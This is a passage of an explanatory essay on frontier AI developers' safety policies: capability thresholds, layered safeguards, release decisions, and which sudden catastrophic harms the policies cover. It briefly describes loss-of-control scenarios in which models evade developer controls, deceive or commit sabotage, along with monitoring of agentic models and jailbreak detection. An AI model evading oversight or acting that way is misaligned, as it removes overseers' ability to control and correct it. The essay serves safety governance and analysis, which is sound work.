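# Frontier AI safety policies and sudden catastrophic risks: what developers commit to before release

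## What frontier safety policies promise before release

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a frontier developer explains which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do about the results. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published a frontier safety policy. The policies cover harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic or a large attack on critical infrastructure. Most everyday faults, such as wrong answers or offensive text, fall under other rules. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and laws in California and the European Union now require something similar.

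Most policies are built around an if-then commitment that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place before going further. X is a capability threshold, a described level of ability such as helping a science graduate make a known biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a capable model less likely. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who can use it, or protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer. Going further usually means external deployment, which is releasing the model to people outside the company. Because the commitment is conditional, a developer can agree to expensive measures without first settling when, or whether, a dangerous capability will appear.

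### One model's path to release

For example, OpenAI assessed a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. Astra is the first model the company has placed at the higher of its two danger levels.

Pre-release work begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm: who would use it, for what, and what it would provide that they lack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second version of the company's policy, under which it tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Astra raised concern in cybersecurity.

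For each area, OpenAI sets a High threshold for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once connected to the right tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in computer security if, with suitable tools and access but no human direction, it can find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

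Developers cannot run a real attack to test a model, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties, describes automated evaluations that every covered model goes through before deployment. A weak result can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. After a strong result, which does not settle the question, the company seeks further evidence from red-teamers (specialists who attack the model on purpose) and outside evaluators, and then makes an overall judgement. It treats a single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may draw out more later. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has at times proceeded as if the model had. It did something similar with Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that the model might meet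 the Critical threshold and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported, paused internal activities involving it until they met stricter security controls. After more evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold.

OpenAI requires a model rated High to have safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system for its advanced models that can use external tools. Smaller models called classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Constantin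 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the system's computing overhead at about 20%.

Safeguards for outside users come in layers, on the assumption that some attempts will get past any one of them. The public log that Anthropic (2026) keeps of changes to its own policy includes a plan from October 2024 with four:

- access controls, which fit the restrictions to the group of users and allow exceptions for partners the company has vetted;
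- classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and can step in while the model is still writing;
- slower classifiers that examine exchanges in more depth afterwards;
- detection of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), with a procedure for patching them quickly.

Someone then has to decide whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these steps, is acceptable. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend release or ask for more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable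 conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

Those conditions matter because the process continues after release. The developer watches for misuse, investigates incidents and can reopen its assessment. A released model may gain abilities through further training, or become riskier when someone connects it to new tools. OpenAI therefore decides at least every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models.

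### Misuse and loss of control

These policies address harms that arise in two main ways, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model helps, for instance by supplying expertise the person lacks. That person may be an ordinary customer who has found a jailbreak, or a thief who has copied the weights and can run the model without monitoring. In loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, and it may cause harm even if nobody intended it. OpenAI includes in this category models that evade the controls of their developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

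Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, does little to stop a model that has acquired a goal of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, ties misuse to a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He ties loss of control to how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

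Misuse and loss of control also call for different evidence. To assess misuse, a developer mainly needs to know what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, but to assess loss of control, it also needs to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have at least moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic thinks a developer whose systems pass this threshold should be able to argue strongly that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. The argument can rest at first on what the systems are unable to do, but as they improve, it has to draw on monitoring and on evidence that they are not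 inclined to deceive.

Several policies also cover automated AI research, which does not fit neatly under either heading. Anthropic includes it because AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

### Release and internal deployment

A developer may deploy a model internally before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. The developer's own staff and systems then use the model for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from outside systems. During internal deployment, it monitors the model closely and tests alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. At external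 deployment, it adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

An if-then commitment that takes effect only at release does not cover the first two stages, and the policies differ in how far they cover them. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. This duty to report on a model already in use is weaker than a condition that must be met before use begins.

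### Origins

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The first version matched levels of capability with sets of mitigations called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

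OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish similar policies. Four more have joined since. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

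### What the policies share and where they differ

All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Fewer include the elements that would stop a company. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. According to METR, the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so these companies promise safeguards without specifying which capabilities would require stronger ones.

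The table compares the policies of the five developers named at the start. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and any of these companies may have revised its policy since.

| Developer and policy | Version | Risk areas | Before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Established protections or better against chemical and biological misuse; a published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
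| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 (METR, December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Mitigations for dangerous capabilities, or a halt to deployment | The company |
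| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Text current in December 2025 (METR) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Mitigations, or a halt to deployment; development stops too if a critical risk resists mitigation | The company |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Text current in December 2025 (METR) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Mitigations, or a halt to deployment, with an emphasis on benchmark scores | The company |

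Every developer in the table judges its own model. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what other companies' systems already pose.

Developers' policies cover different risk areas. Anthropic's version 3.4 sets no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the areas that version 2.2 covered. OpenAI's first Critical designation was in this area. OpenAI handles political persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. It does include harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before release.

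Similar thresholds can also use different baselines. Most misuse thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes access to nothing better than the best models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a threshold does not become harder to reach just because rival models already offer the same help. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which on a plain reading could let a model pass if something else on the market already enabled that scenario.

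A threshold does not always describe a single model. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both can be true, but a reader who thinks of the threshold as a test that each new model passes or fails would find them hard to reconcile.

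The policies also vary in how strongly they are worded. xAI's framework lists thresholds and procedures the company "may utilize". METR found no conditions in it for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and no schedule for evaluations. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise unilaterally.

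Developers also keep revising their policies. Anthropic went through five versions between February and July 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, the company was considering another update in November to preserve human control over the development of its models. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, though its September post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 version.

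## What makes a catastrophe sudden

Frontier safety policies concentrate on harm that could happen faster than people outside the developer can respond. They leave out most of the harm that AI models can do, including some on a very large scale. A sudden catastrophe is very large harm that is finished or unstoppable before an effective response arrives from outside the developer. The time available for a response varies with the harm. An hour may be too short for a company whose engineers need a day to restore its network, and a month may be too short for health services that need a year to obtain a vaccine.

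### The five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit attempt to write this idea into a policy. OpenAI adds a capability to its Tracked Categories only if the risk from that capability meets all five of the company's criteria.

The risk has to be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to the harm. The harm does not need to have happened before. OpenAI notes that an unprecedented harm may still call for significant safeguards.

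The risk has to be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm. This criterion can exclude even sudden harms, such as a nuclear explosion. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, a list of areas it studies without setting thresholds. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain.

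The harm has to be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also has to be net new, meaning that the same people could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. A well-known pathogen can therefore count as a new risk if a trained team could have made it in 2021 but a novice can make it only with a model's help.

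Finally, the risk has to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Under OpenAI's definition, once an outcome such as the release of a pathogen has happened, its severe harms must either be felt immediately or be inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. A cyberattack that cut power to hospitals across a country could qualify as instantaneous even if engineers restored the supply the next day. An engineered virus that took months to spread could qualify as irremediable if nobody had the means to halt it.

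"Irremediable" is narrower than "irreversible". Every death is irreversible, so a test of irreversibility alone would include almost any lethal risk. Whether a harm is irremediable depends on whether anyone can still prevent further deaths. The industry does not use the two words consistently. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which several frontier developers founded, describes impacts that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

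### From Meta to OpenAI, and since

OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its criteria. In February 2025, about two months before OpenAI's revision, Meta (2025) listed four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's wording of the last criterion is nearly identical, with "severe harms" in place of "catastrophic impacts". OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion, while Meta had included something close to it under plausibility by requiring at least one threat scenario that its staff could simulate.

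Meta kept the wording of this test in its new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 8 April 2026. Meta acknowledges in the framework that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable. It calls these harms serious but leaves them to other safety processes. Meta also added loss of control to its risk areas, and it now requires mitigations before release if a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even when the model would not uniquely enable one.

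OpenAI has also kept the test. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but it did not change which harms count.

Neither company applies the speed criterion very strictly. One danger OpenAI associates with a High rating in cybersecurity is that automation would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, which could mean many thousands of small, repairable break-ins. In biology, OpenAI worries about the frequency of terrorist attacks as well as their scale. Meta includes large-scale fraud among its catastrophic outcomes and gives the example of "pig butchering", a scam in which the fraudster slowly wins a victim's trust before taking their savings.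 Losses from such scams build up victim by victim, while banks and police have chances to intervene, so it is hard to see them as instantaneous or irremediable. The companies seem to use the criterion to choose subjects, and then include scenarios within those subjects that would not meet it on their own.

### How large the harm must be

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers certain risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates this threshold as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion, leaving out serious injuries. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, defines systemic risk without a threshold for deaths or financial losses.

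| Text | Size of harm | Speed and reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | Large-scale and devastating; no number | Must be instantaneous or irremediable |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No explicit test, but the harm must come from a single incident |
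| EU Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market through effects on health, safety, rights or society; no number | Speed and difficulty of reversal add weight but are not essential |

OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. The company says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. A legislature has a different purpose because it must also decide when a company owes the public an explanation.

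California's "single incident" wording partly serves the same purpose as OpenAI's speed criterion. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to defraud a million people of $1,000 each. The total is $1 billion, but a court might well treat the frauds as a million separate incidents. An attack that destroyed $1 billion of equipment overnight would easily count as a single incident. The wording would also cover harm that unfolded over a year from one release of a pathogen, because it requires a common origin but sets no deadline.

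Under the EU Code, a risk can be systemic without being fast, but it is more likely to count as systemic if it may outpace mitigation, if the damage would be difficult or impossible to undo, or if a few people could set off very large effects. Because speed is not required, the Code can include harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that developers must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

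### Growth against response time

Whether people can limit a spreading harm depends on how fast it grows and how fast they respond. Response time runs from the first harm until countermeasures take effect, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it.

Suppose that harm starts at a level H₀ and doubles every d. After a time t it has reached H₀ × 2^(t/d). If the response takes a time R and stops the growth completely, the harm stays below a limit L only if

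R < d × log₂(L / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting level and the limit. Multiplying it by the doubling time gives the time available.

The Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft's database software, is an extreme case. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached at least 75,000 of them. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or about 140 seconds. To keep the total lower, defenders would have had to detect the worm, understand it and block it everywhere within that time.

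In reality they would have had a little longer, because the worm's own traffic soon clogged the network and slowed its spread. It infected 90% of the vulnerable machines in about ten minutes, still too fast for people to organise a defence across the internet. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread far more slowly, doubling about every 37 minutes, and infected some 359,000 machines. The formula gives roughly 11 hours for an outbreak of that size, enough time for an alert administrator to do something useful, and the real one took just under 14.

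A disease that starts with 10 cases and doubles every three days reaches a million cases after about 16.6 doublings, or about 50 days. A response has to take effect before then to keep the total below a million. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine from a Western manufacturer, Pfizer–BioNTech's, was approved by the British regulator on 2 December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January. The full response time was longer, because people had been falling ill for weeks before the genome was published. A response that took 326 days would keep the hypothetical outbreak below a million cases only if the disease doubled no faster than about every 20 days.

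Changing the starting level or the limit makes little difference because both are inside the logarithm. Accepting ten times as many cases adds about 10 days in the outbreak, and accepting ten times as many infected machines would have added about 28 seconds against Slammer. If deaths double every three days, moving from a legal threshold of 50 deaths to a corporate one in the thousands (say, 5,000) adds about 20 days. But if the harm takes twice as long to double, the time available also doubles.

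The formula also connects the two halves of OpenAI's phrase. Harm is instantaneous if the first blow already exceeds the limit, as a large explosion might, leaving no doublings in which to respond. If no remedy exists at all, R has no finite value and the harm is irremediable at any speed. Many of the cases that worry developers fall between these extremes, because a remedy exists or could exist but would come too late. Covid-19 vaccines were feasible, so OpenAI's criterion covers a comparable pandemic only if "feasible" means feasible in time, which is probably the sensible reading.

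This is a very simple model and it can mislead in several ways:

- Nothing doubles forever. An outbreak that kept doubling every three days from 10 cases would pass the world's population in about 90 days. Long before then, it would run short of people to infect, and many would have changed their behaviour.
- Most responses are partial. Quarantine or network filters may slow the growth without ending it, which buys time for something better. Health authorities contained the original SARS virus in 2003, after about 8,000 cases, through isolation and quarantine and without a vaccine. The date of the first vaccine is therefore a poor measure of response time for a disease that other measures can control.
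- Cases are not the same as harm. If an infection takes three weeks to kill and cases double every three days, there have been seven doublings since today's victims caught it. About 128 times as many people have now been infected. A government that waits for deaths before acting has already let most of the coming harm begin.

The formula also doesn't estimate how likely such an event is. Calculating with it how quickly a response would have to arrive requires the doubling time, which for a new pathogen or worm is usually known only after it has started to spread.

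### Cases that strain the definition

An engineered pandemic seems slow compared with a computer worm, but it is the example that best fits the purpose of the policies. OpenAI says that spreading the ability to create a highly dangerous new agent could cause millions of deaths, "with few available societal safeguards". Some safeguards do exist, and the experience with SARS suggests that their effectiveness depends heavily on the pathogen. People with SARS were most infectious after they developed symptoms, so isolating the sick worked. Isolation was much less effective against Covid-19, which people often passed on before they felt ill. An attacker choosing a pathogen for its ability to spread would presumably prefer one that spreads before symptoms appear. Not every pandemic is irremediable, but one caused by a deliberately chosen pathogen might come close.

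A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, and the developer has no way to get every copy back. Severe harm follows only if someone uses the stolen model, which may happen months later or never. OpenAI and Meta do not list theft as a catastrophic outcome, but both treat protecting the weights as one of the safeguards against the outcomes they do list. That seems right, because theft mainly limits the developer's ability to respond. A developer can watch for misuse on its own service, block an account or withdraw a model, but none of these measures works on a copy in someone else's hands. Any later attack with the stolen model therefore starts with fewer countermeasures in place and takes longer to respond to. Publishing the weights has much the same effect.

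Meta handles loss of control in a similar way. It looks for the failure of two means of control: understanding a system before deployment and overseeing it while it operates. It does not try to list every catastrophe that could follow, because it thinks many of them, and their timing, may be impossible to foresee. This approach is practical, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that catastrophic impacts must be immediate or inevitable, since a model that has escaped oversight might cause enormous harm or someone might shut it down within hours.

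### Persuasion and manipulation

Developers disagree most openly about mass persuasion, the use of AI to change what large numbers of people believe or do. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, but removed it in Version 2. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented the removal as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk.

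OpenAI gave narrower reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its specific definition of severe harm, that persuasion does not fit the criteria, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It did not say that persuasion is too slow. It continued to investigate influence operations, to support technical standards and state laws that help people see where content came from, and to prohibit the use of its products to manipulate political views.

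OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, but treated it differently from the other risks. The company has set out three levels of capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm in those other areas, but does not yet do so for manipulation.

There is a fair case for OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release, but it depends on somebody seeing the messages. The damage an influence operation does depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control, which audience they reach and what else that audience hears. A laboratory test of one model reveals little about any of these. If the campaign has to reach people repeatedly over weeks, investigators also have some time to find it. But once a campaigner runs a model on private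 hardware, the developer sees nothing, and the social media company may see only ordinary-looking posts.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, has a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. Google DeepMind (2025) says it defined its thresholds to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance, so it has evidently decided that manipulation can be one of them. The threshold obliges the company to keep trying to measure this capability before release, though it does not prove that anyone can measure it well. OpenAI relies more on what it can observe after release.

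Persuasion can also be sudden when there is a deadline. A false recording that spreads the night before an election may do all its damage before fact-checkers publish anything, even if they would have been effective with another week. The time available is the time left until the vote, so the doubling formula hardly matters. It is less clear whether the result is irremediable. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, after intelligence services had described a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. The rerun provided a remedy, but it took several months and there was a bitter argument over whether the court had been right to order it. A country with weaker courts, or a constitution that allowed no rerun, might have had no remedy.

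### Harm that accumulates

A policy that covers only sudden harms may overlook the ones that do the most damage in the end. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In the decisive scenario, a very capable AI system causes an abrupt event from which humanity cannot recover. In the accumulative scenario, smaller disruptions interact over a long period. Manipulation erodes trust, insecure systems leave infrastructure exposed, and economic shocks weaken governments. None of these is a catastrophe alone, but together they make society so fragile that an event it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

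The final event in Kasirzadeh's story may be fast, but it is catastrophic because earlier damage has left people less able to respond. In terms of the formula, R has been growing for years. This makes it harder to treat sudden and gradual harms as separate problems for separate institutions. A developer concerned only with sudden catastrophes still has a reason to care about gradual harm if it weakens hospitals, emergency services or public trust in official warnings.

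In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could lead to disaster without a sudden event. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, people lose much of their leverage over these institutions. The losses may reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape politics, and governments that no longer depend on taxes from labour have less reason to resist. No single AI system has to seize power, and each step may look like a sensible commercial decision. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to.

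Gradual disempowerment would be slow, but on this account it would also be irremediable, so it could satisfy OpenAI's fifth criterion. The Preparedness Framework would exclude it mainly because the framework requires risks to be measurable, and no evaluation of one model can show how much influence humans will retain after thousands of organisations have adopted many different models. Meta excludes it more directly, by leaving gradual harms to other processes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi similarly complains that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong, and requires a threat model that meets every criterion at once. A real danger can therefore fail the test because nobody has yet worked out how to measure it.

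The usual reply is that slow harms leave time for other institutions to act. A regulator can study the labour market for years and then propose a law. Courts can award damages, voters can remove a government, and researchers can publish evidence that changes people's minds. None of them can do much in the 140 seconds that Slammer would have allowed. Developers have limited staff and attention, so it makes sense for them to concentrate before release on the harms that nobody else will have a chance to stop. They also have no particular authority to decide how a society should divide work between people and machines.

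The reply is strongest for harms that are visible and still reversible, such as a wave of fraud. It is weaker when people have time to act but don't. Doctors were warning about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for ordinary cars didn't stop until 2021. The reply is weakest against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because it depends on courts, voters and regulators keeping their present powers until they need them. Extra time is of little use if they are losing their ability to act in the meantime.

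Testing before release may not be the right tool, because blocking one model would do little about a process driven by the combined choices of companies, consumers and governments, and no developer could say which release had taken it too far. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence across the economy, culture and the state, and strengthening the ways people exercise it. A developer could help by publishing data on how customers use its models and which tasks they hand over completely. Mostly, others would have to act on that information, and they would need to begin while they still had the power to change course.

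## The argument for preventing sudden harm before release

A developer can leave most of the work on gradual harms to others. With sudden harms, it may be the last organisation that has a chance to act. That is the main reason for having safeguards in place before release, instead of waiting to see what people do with a model. The full argument has six premises:

1. Some harms that AI makes possible would outrun any response.
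2. For those harms, it is unacceptable to wait for the first event and learn from it.
3. A developer's decision to release a model makes a real difference to whether the harm happens.
4. The developer can recognise the danger beforehand.
5. Safeguards can reduce the danger enough.
6. Developers will act accordingly.

The argument depends on all six premises. For example, if a developer's decision made no difference, the developer could correctly identify a dangerous model and withhold it without preventing any harm.

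The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents the argument as a policy proposal. It was written by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea a year earlier. His example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to, but a capable enough model would offer the expertise to anyone. Karnofsky suggests a threshold at which someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months would have more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with the model's help. Under his proposal, a developer whose model reached that threshold should not release it, or even store it, until determined users reliably fail to get the advice and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal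 the weights.

Karnofsky also argues for making the commitment early, because dangerous capabilities might appear quickly while the safeguards against them take a long time to develop. A company that starts work on a safeguard only after its tests find a dangerous capability may have to choose between a long delay and an unsafe release.

### Harms that outrun any response

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb that used it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough.

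Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the United States had closed its physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once cities began to explode, governments might have been willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but by then the materials and the knowledge would have been everywhere. Bostrom argues that people cannot un-invent things, and that it was luck that nuclear weapons were difficult to make.

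A technology can be this dangerous even if it is somewhat harder to use. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year of work. If they produce one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities will probably survive. But a single successful group anywhere could kill billions if the work produces a pathogen that only has to be released once.

Because so many people are alive, someone will probably be willing to try. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. Suppose 100 million people can use a model and one in a million of them, or 100 people, fits that description. If one in a hundred of those people tries in a given year, with the 10% chance of success in Karnofsky's threshold, we should expect one catastrophe every ten years. If only one person in 100 million fits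 the description, the expected interval is a thousand years. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how common such people are, which nobody has measured.

Bostrom writes about much larger disasters than the policies cover. He defines the devastation of civilisation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether any technology will make that likely. The argument for a safety policy rests on a weaker claim, that some AI-enabled harms could kill thousands of people before anyone could stop them. Past computer worms and epidemics spread fast enough to make that claim credible, though they don't show that a model can give an attacker the means to cause such harm.

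### Whether smaller incidents would come first

The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raises a practical doubt about this argument: small misuse would probably come to light before large misuse. The developer can then withdraw the model if people can reach it only through the developer's own service.

Developers do catch misuse, and they can withdraw features quickly. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's monitoring has detected scams, influence operations and malware campaigns, and that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the results.

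Whether the warning comes first depends on how many small incidents people notice for each catastrophe. Suppose every attempt at misuse has a chance s of causing a small incident that someone traces to the model, and a chance q of causing a catastrophe. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

q / (q + s)

If there are 99 traceable small incidents for every catastrophe, the chance is 1%. If there are only four, it is 20%.

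In cybersecurity, s is probably large because criminals attack companies every day, many victims notice, and investigators can examine the attackers' tools. It may be very small in biology, where a failed experiment in a rented laboratory harms nobody and a competent group has strong reasons to keep its work secret until it is ready.

Small attacks may also go unrecognised. Between 1990 and 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, sprayed preparations of botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo. The preparations proved harmless, and the authorities did not realise that anyone had attempted an attack. In June 1994 the group released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. There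 had been several warnings, but nobody had interpreted them in time.

Withdrawal also has limits. It works well against an attacker who needs the model throughout, as a criminal might when using an AI agent to break into networks. But it does little once the model has given someone instructions, because the user keeps them after losing the account, and it has no effect on copied weights.

A developer whose model is available only through its own service has a fair chance of learning from small cyber incidents in time to prevent larger ones. It should be much less confident of doing so with pathogens, because the first attempt anyone notices may already be large.

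### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

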